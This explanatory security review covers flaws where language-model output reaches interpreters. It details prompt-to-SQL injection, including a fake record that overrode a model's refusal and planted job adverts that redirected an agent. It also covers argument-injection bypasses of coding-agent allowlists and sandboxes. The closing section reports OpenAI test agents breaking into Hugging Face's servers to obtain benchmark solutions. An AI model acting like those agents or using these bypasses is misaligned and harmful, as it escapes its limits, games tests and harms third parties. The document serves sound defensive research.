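Here *S* is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the functions that ran match the ones leading to the sink. *D* equals *x*^(−*k*), where *x* is the shortest distance in the code between the functions that ran and the sink, so a prompt that gets closer scores higher. *P* is a penalty that grows each time AgentFuzz reuses the prompt or its chain of functions. The weights α, β and *k* are adjustable.

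AgentFuzz then changes the high-scoring prompts, either by rewording them so that the agent picks a different tool or by altering their data to satisfy a condition in the code. For the document search tool, it would use the logic solver Z3 to work out that the argument needs the special phrase and a colon, and then edit the matching part of the prompt.

AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 of 20 widely used open-source agents that offer web services. Liu, Zhang and colleagues confirmed that all 34 were exploitable. They report that the tool's precision, the share of its reports that were real, was 33 times that of LLMSmith. This implies a precision of about 3 percent for LLMSmith, far lower than the false-positive rate in LLMSmith's own paper suggests. However, the two papers examined different software, and a chain of calls that exists in a framework may be impossible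 to exploit in a finished agent.

TaintP2X (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) detects what its title calls "prompt-to-anything" injection in applications built on language models. Ma and colleagues group it with LLMSmith and AgentFuzz as work that defines vulnerabilities to suit a particular detection task, whereas Ma and colleagues wanted a definition that would also work for counting vulnerabilities.

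### How common the flaw is

Ma and colleagues began with 230 open-source components listed on huntr, a platform that pays rewards for flaws in AI software. Three public databases contained 2,888 distinct vulnerabilities for these components. Five researchers examined the records and kept 116, which form the data set LiLCVE. It has two categories:

- **LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities (41).** An attack works only if a language model does something, such as writing code that the software then runs.
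- **LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities (75).** The flaw is in a system that uses a language model, but an attack doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. For example, an ordinary request might let an outsider write files to the wrong place.

The first category makes up only 1.4 percent of the original records. Similarly, a model was a necessary step in 11 of the 1,229 vulnerabilities in an earlier data set. Most of the recorded flaws in AI software are therefore conventional. These figures cover only reported flaws, so they don't measure how many applications are vulnerable. Ma and colleagues also left doubtful cases out of the first category.

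The largest group in that category, with 20 of the 41 flaws, involves running generated code or expressions. Just over half of the 41 are rated critical. This is a higher share than among other vulnerabilities, but the paper gives two different figures for the gap, so the comparison is less certain than the count. Such data sets don't cover companies' private software, but the problem exists there too. In 2026, NVIDIA still listed tools that allow arbitrary code execution among the failures its red team typically saw in exploitable agents.

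### What automatic repair can fix

Ma and colleagues also tested whether AI systems could repair the flaws, using all 20 combinations of five repair tools and four models. A repair counted as successful only if the software still built, blocked every attack in the tests and passed every test of its normal functions. The attack tests replayed fixed malicious outputs instead of calling a live model, much as NVIDIA had done with PandasAI.

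On average, the combinations repaired 25.8 percent of the LLM-in-the-loop flaws they attempted, 10.8 percentage points fewer than for the ecosystem flaws. The best combination was OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex. It repaired 22 of the 41, divided as follows:

| What happens to the model's output | Flaws | Repaired by the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| The software runs it as code or an expression | 20 | 15 |
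| A database runs it as a query | 7 | 2 |
| It selects a tool or supplies the tool's arguments | 7 | 2 |
| An interface displays it as HTML or other markup | 4 | 1 |
| A parser or similar component processes it, as in vLLM | 3 | 2 |

Ma and colleagues suspect that the first group is easier because a call to `eval` or `exec` is explicit and appears in one place. The other groups are so small that one more success would change their rates a lot.

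Other differences between the two categories, such as programming language or severity, might explain part of the gap. The odds of a successful repair were 42 percent lower for LLM-in-the-loop flaws before adjusting for such factors, and 22 percent lower after adjusting for all of them together. The developers' own repairs were also larger for these flaws, with a median of 43 changed lines, compared with 14 in the other category.

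Depending on the repair tool, 27 to 44 percent of the failed repairs kept the software working but left at least one attack open, and another 11 to 25 percent stopped the attacks but broke a normal function.

Source filters cause trouble in SQL as well as in Python. In LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, SQL written by a model could create files by making the database engine SQLite attach a new database. A repair tool added a filter for dangerous keywords, but the filter also rejected harmless queries containing a name like "attach". LlamaIndex's developers instead used SQLite's authorisation feature, which blocks the action when a query attempts it and still allows legitimate reads.

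## SQL written by a model and run by a database

LlamaIndex's developers relied on the database engine to allow or reject each query. Developers of every text-to-SQL assistant, which turns a question in ordinary language into a database query, runs it and puts the result into words, must choose whether to do the same.

Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2025), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, describe how LangChain does this for a job board. When a user asks for the five best-paid jobs in London, the steps are:

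1. LangChain puts the question into a prompt, together with the names of the database's tables and columns and a form with blank fields for the query, the result and the answer.
2. The model fills in the query.
3. LangChain stops the model before it reaches the result field. Otherwise the model would invent some jobs.
4. LangChain runs the query and copies the rows from the database into the result field.
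5. The model reads the form and writes the answer.

LangChain calls this an SQL chain, and it runs one query per question. An SQL agent can run several, and the model chooses each one after reading the previous results.

### Why separate parameters are not enough

SQL injection is much older than language models and has a standard defence. The programmer writes the query in advance and leaves a placeholder for whatever the visitor types:

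```
SELECT title, salary FROM jobs WHERE city = ?
```

The application sends the database this query and the visitor's text separately. The database parses only the query and treats the text as a value. A visitor who types SQL into the city box gets no jobs, because no city matches that text.

Parameterised queries use placeholders to keep a user's values separate from the fixed part of a query. In a text-to-SQL assistant, the model writes the whole query, so there is no fixed part to protect. A command that deletes a table may not even contain a value that a placeholder could hold. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, still lists parameterised queries among the countermeasures. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian are more exact in their August 2026 study of web vulnerabilities. They consider the technique necessary when an application inserts a user's value into its own query, but insufficient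 when the model writes the query's structure.

A fixed query with parameters doesn't by itself restrict who can see the result. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian cite a public report about a shop's chatbot. The model only extracted an order number from the conversation and passed it to a lookup function, which never checked whether the order belonged to the person asking. Order numbers were the letters ABC followed by six digits, so an outsider could try them one after another and collect customers' email and delivery addresses. The query needed a second condition that compared the order's owner with the logged-in customer.

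### The prompt-to-SQL study

Pedro and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could protect a database on its own. They built the job board and gave the chatbot's database account full rights over every table, so any protection had to come from the model and its prompt. Their study first appeared in 2023 and came out at a conference in 2025 under the title *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*. The main model was an early version of GPT-3.5. They ran each attack 30 times, with these success rates in percent:

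| Attack | How it arrives | SQL chain | SQL agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | Chat, with no restrictions in the prompt | 100 | 100 |
| Change a user's record | Chat, with no restrictions | 100 | 100 |
| Copy out the table of users | Chat, with no restrictions | 100 | 100 |
| Delete a table | Chat, although the prompt forbids changes | 100 | 100 |
| Read another user's details | Chat, although the prompt forbids it | 100 | 100 |
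| Falsify an answer | A job advert stored in the database | 100 | 60 |
| Replace a user's email address | A job advert stored in the database | Not possible | 100 |

When the prompt contained no restrictions, a plain request was enough to make the chatbot change the database. Once the prompt forbade changes, the model refused a simple request to delete a table, but it complied when the request included a fake record showing that the chatbot had already run the same command.

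To protect personal data, the prompt included the user's number and instructed the model to return only that user's rows. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query that required the user number to be both 1 and 2, which matches no rows. But when user 1 claimed to be user 2, the model dropped the condition that limited the results to user 1.

The last two attacks are indirect prompt injection through the database. Anyone can post a job advert. When another user asks about jobs, the chatbot's query fetches the advert, and LangChain pastes it into the model's prompt. One advert made the chatbot report that there were no jobs. Another made the agent replace a user's email address with the attacker's, which can be enough to take over the account, and then answer the original question without mentioning the change. The second attack doesn't work on an SQL chain, because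 a chain stops after one query.

The team repeated the attacks on six other models, often with simpler prompts. Two, Guanaco and Tulu, were too unreliable to run an agent. On the other four, all the attacks worked except the one on the email address. That attack succeeded fully on Vicuna but not on GPT-4. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 did change the address, but then mentioned it in the answer or repeated the update endlessly.

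### Newer models

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar prompts on newer models without success, and found that simply telling a model to ignore earlier instructions no longer worked reliably. But they did not try to improve the prompts, and the SQL part of their study is a review. In their experiments with web requests, every attack failed against GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

In one of those experiments, the researchers tried to restrict the model by adding a list of permitted addresses to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. This stopped every direct attack. They also planted a customer review claiming that the list now included an internal address. Against Llama 3.3, the attack through a stored review succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts without the list and in all 10 with it. Against GPT-oss, adding the list reduced the successes from 5 to none.

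In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted SQL in table cells and column comments, where a data agent would read it before writing its next query. Data agents combine database queries with other tools, such as Python, to carry out longer analyses. The researchers tried 25 of these attacks on DB-GPT, an open-source data agent, with each of four models. The attacks succeeded 48 percent of the time with GPT-5.2, 44 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 24 percent with each of Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2.

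So GPT-5.2 resisted every attack in one study and failed almost half the time in another. The studies used different software and attacks, and Wang and colleagues counted any unauthorised effect as a success, even one confined to a single response. In May 2026 they also tried the same kind of attack on two commercial services. It succeeded in 24 percent of cases against Google's BigQuery agent but never against Databricks Genie Code, which often cited its security policy when it refused. Which model an assistant uses is therefore a poor guide to how well it will resist attacks.

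### Four defences

Pedro and colleagues also added a chatbot to an existing online bookshop program, loaded about two million reviews and reproduced all their attacks. They then tried four defences, which together stopped every attack, but they tested only their own seven attacks and only GPT-3.5.

Permission hardening uses database roles, which are named sets of permissions. The application keeps two connections open, one for the chatbot, with a role that can only read, and one for the rest of the website, with full rights. If the model writes a command to delete a table, PostgreSQL rejects it, regardless of why the model wrote it. Permission hardening stopped every attack that alters stored data and added almost no delay. It did not stop users from reading one another's data, because the chatbot's role could still read whole tables.

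Query rewriting addresses that problem. Suppose the `users` table has three rows:

| user_id | name | email |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Alice | alice@example.org |
| 5 | Ben | ben@example.org |
| 9 | Chloe | chloe@example.org |

Ben, who has logged in as user 5, asks the chatbot for everyone's email address, and the model writes `SELECT email FROM users`. Before the query reaches the database, a parser replaces the table's name with a smaller query in brackets:

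```
SELECT email
FROM (SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5) AS own_rows
```

The inner query selects Ben's row, and the outer query can read only what the inner one returns, so Ben gets his own email address. If he convinces the model that he is Alice, it may write `SELECT email FROM users WHERE user_id = 2`. The rewritten query searches for user 2 in a set containing only user 5, so it returns nothing. The user ID 5 comes from the login session, which neither Ben nor the model can change.

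Rewriting queries took 1.87 milliseconds on average and stopped both attacks that read other users' data. But the developer has to list every sensitive table with its condition, and the parser has to find every reference to those tables, however the model writes the query. Rewriting also doesn't protect against instructions hidden in text that users are supposed to read, such as reviews.

PostgreSQL's row-level security can attach a condition like Ben's to the table itself, although Pedro and colleagues treat permissions as applying only to whole tables. The engine then applies the condition without a separate parser, but this works only if it can identify the user. According to Wang and colleagues, many data agents connect through one shared account with more rights than most of their users have, so the database cannot identify the user behind a query.

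Neither method is enough when users are allowed to see totals that include other people's rows. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks for the total tax paid in all regions, then for the total in all regions except North. If North has only one taxpayer, the difference is that person's tax. Attacks that combine permitted queries in this way succeeded in 12 percent of cases on BigQuery and in 16 to 44 percent on DB-GPT, depending on the model. A defence has to track what the answers reveal together.

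The third defence is a second model, which Pedro and colleagues call the LLM guard. It checks the rows returned by the database for signs of an attack before the first model reads them. If it finds any, the software abandons the request. The guard stopped both attacks through stored text. Each check took about 0.4 seconds, which added 8 to 20 percent to the time needed to answer a question. Because the guard runs after the query, it cannot prevent harm from that query. It can also be fooled, as PandasAI's checking agent can.

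*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes a stricter design, in which a model writes the query and the Python code that displays the result, but no model reads the rows. Instructions in the database therefore cannot influence a model. However, the assistant cannot summarise reviews or choose its next query based on the last result, and the display can still reveal data that the user should not see.

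In the fourth defence, preloading, the application fetches the logged-in user's data and puts it in the prompt before the conversation, so the model doesn't need to query it. Like rewriting, this stopped the attacks that read other users' data, and it added 0.7 milliseconds on average. Including the data makes every prompt more expensive, and a long history may not fit. For firm protection, the developer must also withdraw the chatbot's access to the personal tables, or the model can still query them. Preloading doesn't help against attacks that put instructions in reviews.

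None of the four restricts how much work a query can cause. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, an agent called LAMBDA joined two tables of 13.8 million rows each without a condition to match them, which would produce about 190 trillion combinations of rows. The agent stopped responding for 30 minutes. A read-only role would have allowed the query, because it was valid and changed no data, but a time limit in the database would have stopped it.

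### When SQL opens a third language

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* argues that a model's SQL needs less sandboxing than its Python, because SQL is a specialised language and databases have their own access rights. That is reasonable if the database account has few rights, but with more rights, SQL can do more than read and change tables. PostgreSQL's `COPY` command can send rows to a shell command on the server, so SQL that a model writes to answer a question in English can run programs there. The function `pg_read_file` returns the contents of a file, and PostgreSQL can also load extensions and run functions written in other languages, including Python.

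Two flaws published in September 2026 show how this can happen. Both affected servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting assistants to tools. An MCP server is a program that gives any assistant supporting the standard access to tools, such as one that runs database queries.

One of the servers, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, was read-only by default and checked the model's SQL against a denylist. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), a crafted `COPY` command could pass the check and start a program on the database's host. An attacker needed no account, only a way to place the command in content that the assistant processed for a legitimate user. The flaw affected databases that customers managed themselves, and only when the assistant's account had superuser rights or a role that allowed it to start programs. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), from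 five days earlier, describes a gap in the same denylist that let SQL change data. Version 1.1.7 fixed both.

The other server, Postgres MCP Pro, had a restricted mode that checked the names of functions in a query. VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* reports that this mode skipped the check in the FROM clause, which normally names the tables to read but can also contain function calls. An attacker could call a function there that reads files. OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) rates the severity 9.2 out of 10. A query rewriter could fail in the same way if its parser missed a place where a table name can appear.

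In both cases, the database could have refused the action itself. AWS calls a dedicated account with minimal privileges "the strongest control", and Forkast, a news site, recommends withholding the permission to read files. For an assistant that only answers questions, their advice amounts to this:

| PostgreSQL permission | What it opens | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Superuser | Everything, including files and programs on the server; it also bypasses row-level security | Withhold |
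| `pg_execute_server_program` | Programs on the server | Withhold |
| `pg_read_server_files` | Files on the server | Withhold |
| `INSERT`, `UPDATE`, `DELETE` | Changes to data | Withhold |
| `CONNECT`, `USAGE`, `SELECT` | Reading tables | Grant only for the parts of the database the assistant needs |

AWS also advises making every transaction by this account read-only. That setting cannot replace the withheld permissions, because it blocks only changes to the database's own tables. An account with those permissions could still send rows to a program.

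Functions written in procedural languages need a separate check. In PostgreSQL, only a superuser can create functions in Python, but other accounts can normally call them. An administrator should therefore review the existing functions and revoke permission to call any that access files or run programs.

### Other database tool servers

Anthropic, which introduced MCP, published a reference server for PostgreSQL that was also meant to be read-only. Datadog's *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains how it failed. The server opened a read-only transaction, ran the model's query inside it and then rolled it back. But it accepted several statements in one string, so the first could close the transaction and the next could delete every table.

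An account with few rights would have prevented the deletion but not every attack. The server reused its connections, and a setting from one request stayed in force for the next. An attacker could set the query time limit to one millisecond, which would make most other users' queries on that connection fail. An attacker could also remove a time limit meant to stop long-running queries.

The repair sends the model's query as a prepared statement, which PostgreSQL limits to a single SQL command. Prepared statements are normally used to keep parameters separate from the query, but here there are no parameters. The repaired server also closes the connection after each request.

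A researcher first reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the server's release. Zed Industries, a software company, released a fixed copy in April 2025. Anthropic fixed its source code in May and archived the project, but did not update the published package. In August, people were still downloading the flawed package about 21,000 times a week. In September, GitLab's *CVE-2025-59333* (2025) described another database server, from ExecuteAutomation, that failed to enforce its read-only mode.

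In 2026 Akamai, a cloud and security company, reported on a review of about 300 official MCP servers, in which it used an automated tool to look for flaws. It described three database servers as examples of a wider problem, but gave no count that would show how common the problem is:

- **Apache Doris.** The server checked the query but not the database name that it placed in front of it, and an attacker could put SQL in the name. A placeholder can't hold a database name, but the server could have compared the name with a list of existing databases.
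- **Apache Pinot.** The server accepted any query that began with `SELECT`. In its network mode it required no login, so anyone who could reach it could query the database. The flaw received the maximum severity of 10.
- **Alibaba RDS.** The server gave out descriptions of tables without a login. Alibaba decided not to change it.

In Microsoft's SQL MCP Server (Microsoft, 2026), an administrator instead lists the tables, views and stored procedures (routines saved in the database) that the server offers, and each role can use only the items and operations assigned to it. The protection depends on how carefully the administrator writes the list. Microsoft's simplified example for beginners lets anonymous users perform every operation on a table of customers.

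## Approved shell commands that can start other programs

Command-line utilities rarely have their own permission controls, whereas PostgreSQL can refuse an action to an account that lacks permission for it. When an agent runs `git` or `grep` on a developer's computer, the utility normally has all of that developer's rights, including access to private files and the network.

Coding agents, which read, edit and test software, run these utilities constantly. *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in October 2025, explains that they do so because existing tools are fast and well tested, and because using them saves an agent's developers from writing their own file search. A single task can involve dozens of searches, so most agents run certain commands without asking the user and request approval for the rest.

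The simplest way to decide whether to run a command is an allowlist of command names. In an example from Trail of Bits, the list contains `find`, `grep`, `rg`, `ls`, `cat` and `git`. If the requested program's name is on the list, the host runtime runs the command immediately, whatever its arguments.

What follows the name can matter more than the name. `git` alone has more than a hundred subcommands, many with long lists of options, and some options of ordinary utilities start other programs. They exist for good reasons:

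- A test runner may let its user name a program that launches the tests, such as an emulator for another type of processor.
- A search tool may let its user name a program that converts each file before the search, for instance to extract the text of a PDF.
- A version-control tool may let its user name a program that displays differences between files or contacts a remote server.

If an approved command can start a program named in its arguments, it can be used to start a shell or Python interpreter that the allowlist was meant to block. Changing what an approved command does by controlling its options is called argument injection. GTFOBins and LOLBins, two public catalogues, list hundreds of legitimate programs that attackers can misuse to run code or write files.

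### Three designs that failed

Trail of Bits attacked three popular agents, which it did not name because disclosure to their makers was still under way. In each case a single prompt made the agent run code without the approval it should have requested. The researchers typed the prompts themselves, but they report that the same prompts work when an attacker puts them in code comments, repositories or log output.

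One agent's broad list of approved commands included the Go test runner, with no limits on its options. The researchers' prompt presented an unusual way of running the tests as their normal practice. The agent added an option that made the test runner start a shell, which downloaded and ran a script. Neither the shell nor the download tool was on the list, but the agent checked only programs it started directly.

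Even without special options, a test runner is hard to call safe, because it runs code from the repository, including any test file the agent has changed.

Another agent had a shorter list of approved commands and filtered their options. Its developers had blocked well-known dangerous options, including the one that lets `find` start programs, and the agent could not create a file without asking. However, they had not restricted the options of ripgrep, a search tool, or of the `git` command that displays a saved change. That `git` command can write text supplied by the caller to a file, so it created a file without approval. Ripgrep's conversion option then passed the file to a shell, which executed it. To prevent this, the developers would have had to consider how the options of different programs could be combined.

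The remaining agent used a handler for each tool to build commands, instead of letting the model write them. Trail of Bits calls this design the facade pattern. The model supplied a search term, such as `*.py` for Python files, and the handler built the command for the file-search utility `fd`. But the handler put the term where `fd` also accepts options, so `fd` treated a term that began with a dash as an option. A search request with such a term made `fd` run a file that the agent had just created.

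### Why disabling the shell is not enough

A shell splits a line of text into words and gives some characters a special meaning. A semicolon, for example, separates one command from the next, so an agent that inserts a model's text into the line may run a second command by accident.

The usual repair is to bypass the shell and give the operating system a list of separate arguments:

```
["grep", "error; ls", "log.txt"]
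```

`grep` now searches `log.txt` for the text "error; ls", and `ls` does not run. Trail of Bits found that most agents already start programs this way.

Argument injection still works when the host runtime runs a utility with a list of arguments and doesn't call a shell. The operating system passes the list to the utility unchanged. The list separates the arguments but doesn't mark any of them as data, so the utility's own parsing determines which are options. If an option names a program to start, the utility starts it, and that program can itself be a shell.

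### How a separator turns a search term into data

Suppose a user asks where a manual mentions the option `--count`. A careless handler builds this command:

```
["grep", "--count", "manual.txt"]
```

In the command `grep --count manual.txt`, `grep` reads the user's search term, `--count`, as an option to print the number of matching lines instead of the lines themselves. It then takes `manual.txt` as the search term. Because no file name remains, `grep` waits for text from its standard input, and the user gets either no answer or a meaningless zero.

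The repair is to add a separator, two dashes on their own, which tells `grep` that no more options follow:

```
["grep", "-F", "--", "--count", "manual.txt"]
```

| Item | How `grep` reads it without the separator | How `grep` reads it with the separator |
|---|---|---|
| `--count` | An option | The search term |
| `manual.txt` | The search term | The file to search |

The handler puts its own options before the separator, and the model must not be able to add to them. Here the handler uses `-F`, which makes `grep` treat the term as plain text. Without it, `grep` would treat the term as a regular expression, a small language for describing patterns.

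The separator works only in programs that follow the convention. GNU `find` doesn't follow it reliably, and may still read a later word that begins with a dash as part of its search instructions. The separator also doesn't restrict which files a command can open. A valid search command could read a file of passwords, so the handler has to check the path as well.

Some programs also take code as an ordinary argument. The text editor `sed` runs scripts written in its own language, which in the GNU version includes a command for running shell commands. Putting the `--` separator before a script does not stop `sed` from running it.

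### Repairs to the published cases

CVE-2025-54795 was a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that allowed shell injection rather than argument injection. Claude Code had approved `echo`, which prints text, but a researcher at the security company Cymulate found that misplaced quotation marks in the text could end the `echo` command early and start a second command, which ran without approval. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.20. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025), a reliable attack required a way to get untrusted content into the model's context, and Anthropic has since forced versions older than 1.0.24 to update.

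Cymulate also recovered the allowlist of commands from Claude Code's program files. Each entry was a pattern to check commands against. Many entries allowed any option, but a few, such as those for `man` (which displays manual pages) and `sort`, had a small denylist of options.

Those denylists failed repeatedly. GitLab's *CVE-2025-58764* (September 2025) credited NVIDIA's AI Red Team with finding a bypass that involved ripgrep. *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* (RyotaK, 2026) described eight more. By then the patterns for `man` and `sort` excluded more of the shell's special characters, but the `man` denylist had gained only one option and the `sort` denylist had gained none. Each command still had an option outside its denylist that could start a program.

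In other cases, Claude Code and the utility parsed the same command differently. Git accepts shortened option names, just as GNU `grep` accepts `--cou` for `--count`, so a filter that looked for a forbidden option's full name missed the abbreviations. The filter for `xargs`, a utility that runs other commands, treated the word after every option as that option's value. When an option took no value, the filter skipped a word that `xargs` then ran as a command.

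Anthropic fixed all eight in version 1.0.93 by replacing the denylist with an allowlist, which was a better design but did not prevent every bypass. A flaw involving `find` remained until version 2.0.72, according to the security company Intruder, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-24887* (2026) again attributes it to an error in parsing the command. Also in February 2026, OSV's *GHSA-mhg7-666j-cqg4* (2026) reported that a combination of `echo` and `sed` could bypass the limits on writing files. An allowlist of options protects only if the agent and the utility interpret the text the same way.

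Anthropic accepts much of this in its current documentation for Claude Code. The agent still runs `find`, `grep` and read-only forms of `git` without asking, but it requests approval if `find` would run a program or delete a file, or if it cannot fully parse a command. It also asks if a command such as `sort` contains an unquoted wildcard. The shell replaces a wildcard with the names of matching files, and the command can read a name that begins with a dash as an option. This recreates the `--count` problem even though the model didn't write an option. Anthropic calls rules that try to restrict a command's arguments "fragile" and recommends a sandbox for restrictions that have to hold.

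Cursor, an AI code editor, has had similar flaws. Version 1.3 fixed one, described in MITRE's *CVE-2025-54131* (2025), that let a command missing from the allowlist run inside another command. HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) then described a different shell notation that had the same effect from version 1.3.4 until version 2.0.

NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail* explains that Cursor versions before 2.3 ran some shell built-ins without checking them against the allowlist. Built-ins are commands that the shell runs itself, and some of them change environment variables, the settings that other programs read when they start. Lisichkin's *The Agent Security Paradox* (2026) reports that an attacker could change these variables and wait for the user to approve a harmless command such as `git branch`, which would then run the attacker's code.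 The user would have seen nothing wrong with the command, because the attack didn't require hiding a second command inside it.

Handlers have failed in newer products too. Antigravity, Google's programming environment for agents, passed search terms to `fd` without checking them or adding a separator. *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that Lisichkin told Google about the flaw in January 2026, about three months after Trail of Bits had described the same mistake with the same utility. The attack worked even in Secure Mode, Antigravity's strictest setting, which runs shell commands in a sandbox. Antigravity treated the search as a built-in tool instead of a shell command and ran it before applying the Secure Mode restrictions. Google marked the flaw as fixed on 28 February.

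### Ranking the defences

Trail of Bits ranks sandboxes first, then handlers that validate their input and use separators, and finally allowlists kept as short as possible. It considers an allowlist without a sandbox "fundamentally flawed". The ranking comes from the company's experience auditing agents, not from an experiment comparing the three, but the fixes to Claude Code and Cursor support ranking allowlists last.

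A sandbox comes first because it can work even when nobody has foreseen a dangerous option. The University of Vermont explains in its guidance on Claude Code that the sandbox's file rules cover a command and every process it starts, and that the operating system's kernel enforces them. NVIDIA also argues for controls at this level. But the university notes that these rules don't apply to Claude Code's built-in tool for reading files, and in Antigravity the vulnerable search ran outside the sandbox. A developer therefore has to check which actions the sandbox covers as well as how strict it is.

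Handlers take more work than an allowlist because each tool needs its own handler. With them, the developer decides which options exist and can check each field before building the command, or even limit the model to a small grammar of permitted commands. One missing separator can undo this protection, as it did in Antigravity, but adding a separator is much easier than listing every dangerous option.

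### The case for asking the user

Trail of Bits still recommends asking the user for approval when a chain of commands looks suspicious. A person may also notice that the agent is doing the wrong task, which a sandbox cannot detect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, mentions an agent that misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches on a remote server. A sandbox that allowed access to that server, which many programming tasks need, might have allowed the deletion too. Someone also has to configure a sandbox for each new capability, whereas an approval prompt works immediately.

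People stop reading approval prompts. In March, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93 percent of them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a figure of 97 percent by August. Most commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless, and Anthropic therefore also commissioned an experiment. During a coding session, each of 1,053 paid testers saw one approval prompt for a clearly dangerous command, and 143 (13.6 percent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

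The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers at work may be more careful. Anthropic was also making the case for a product that replaces manual approval. Even so, the drop within a session fits the idea that repetition makes people less attentive. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they pay attention when the questions are less frequent and more substantial. An agent can ask less often by running routine commands in a sandbox and requesting approval only when a command has to leave it.

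Many users reduce approval prompts by approving whole families of commands in advance. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allow every shell command and another 43 percent allow an interpreter such as Python, but it is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. Allowing Python is almost equivalent to allowing every shell command, because a Python program can start any other program.

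Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a language model review the commands. Auto mode disables rules that approve a whole interpreter, since these would let the most dangerous commands skip the review. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the files and web pages that the agent has read, so instructions planted there cannot reach it directly. It blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. In a smaller test in March, it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. In most of the missed cases, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

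In July 2026, the AI Now Institute reported that text planted in a code library could lead Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to run an attacker's program under automatic approval. Anthropic's August post reports that in an outside evaluation the company paid for, none of 720 attempts at indirect prompt injection succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But the evaluators had developed those attacks against an older Claude model, and an attacker can keep adjusting an attack until it works on the current one.

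For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

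## Template code in a dataset configuration: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Some programs evaluate expressions inside configuration settings, such as a file name or a number of rows, before using them. A configuration file can therefore contain code that gets executed, although it looks less dangerous than a shell command. In July 2026, AI agents put code into one such setting and ran it on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models and datasets.

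### How a template engine works

A template engine fills in the blanks in a prepared text. Jinja2, a popular engine for Python, marks each blank with double braces:

```
Dear {{ name }}, your {{ count }} tickets cost {{ count * price }} euros.
```

If the name is Ada, the count is 3 and the price is 20, Jinja2 produces "Dear Ada, your 3 tickets cost 60 euros." Producing the finished text is called rendering. The last blank contains a multiplication, so the engine must be able to do arithmetic. Templates can also contain conditions and loops, which web developers use for things like price lists of varying length.

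Jinja2 is therefore an interpreter, and the danger depends on where an outsider's text enters it. Suppose a customer gives her name as `{{ 7 * 7 }}`. If the program supplies this text as the value of `name`, the letter begins "Dear {{ 7 * 7 }}", because Jinja2 copies values without evaluating them. If the program pastes the text into the template before rendering it, the letter begins "Dear 49". This is called template injection, and CIRCL's *CWE-1336*, an entry in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, links 462 recorded vulnerabilities to it.

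A Jinja2 expression can do harmless multiplication, but it can also read the attributes of Python objects and call functions. This gives an attacker the same routes to dangerous functions as `eval`. In an advisory reproduced by CIRCL, LangChain's developers therefore distinguish between controlling a template's variables and controlling the template itself. The flaw they fixed let an attacker who wrote the template read internal properties of the objects passed to it, even though it was in a simpler notation without loops or function calls.

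Chat software can have the same flaw. According to OSV's *GHSA-frv4-x25r-588m* (2026), the `chat` function in the Giskard Agents framework treated messages as Jinja2 template source. If a developer passed a user's message to this function, the user could run code without involving the model.

### When a configuration file is a program

The setting in the Hugging Face case belonged to fsspec, a Python library that lets programs read files from many kinds of storage in the same way. The library accepts descriptors that list where the pieces of a dataset are stored. Each entry gives a file, the piece's starting position in that file (the offset) and the piece's length.

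A dataset with a thousand equal pieces would need a thousand nearly identical entries. A formula is shorter:

```
"offset": "{{ i * 1000 }}"
```

For pieces 0, 1 and 2, this gives offsets of 0, 1000 and 2000. A reader would take the field for a number, but the software that loads the dataset evaluates it as a template. This makes the descriptor a program, even if every other line is an ordinary setting, and anyone who can write it can also write code for the loader to run.

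### Who carried out the attack

The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing, and nobody had asked them to break into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

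The agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to the test and tried to get them. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves.

The agents wrote hostile files, and a conventional data loader processed them without calling a language model, so the attack was not prompt injection. The same files would have worked if a person had written them.

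Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July. Willison (2026) has the same title. The timeline refers to "the agent", whereas OpenAI describes many agents in separate test runs that passed credentials and methods to one another on an improvised message board. The accounts probably differ because the companies could see different evidence. Hugging Face worked largely from logs it recovered from a computer the agents had used as a base.

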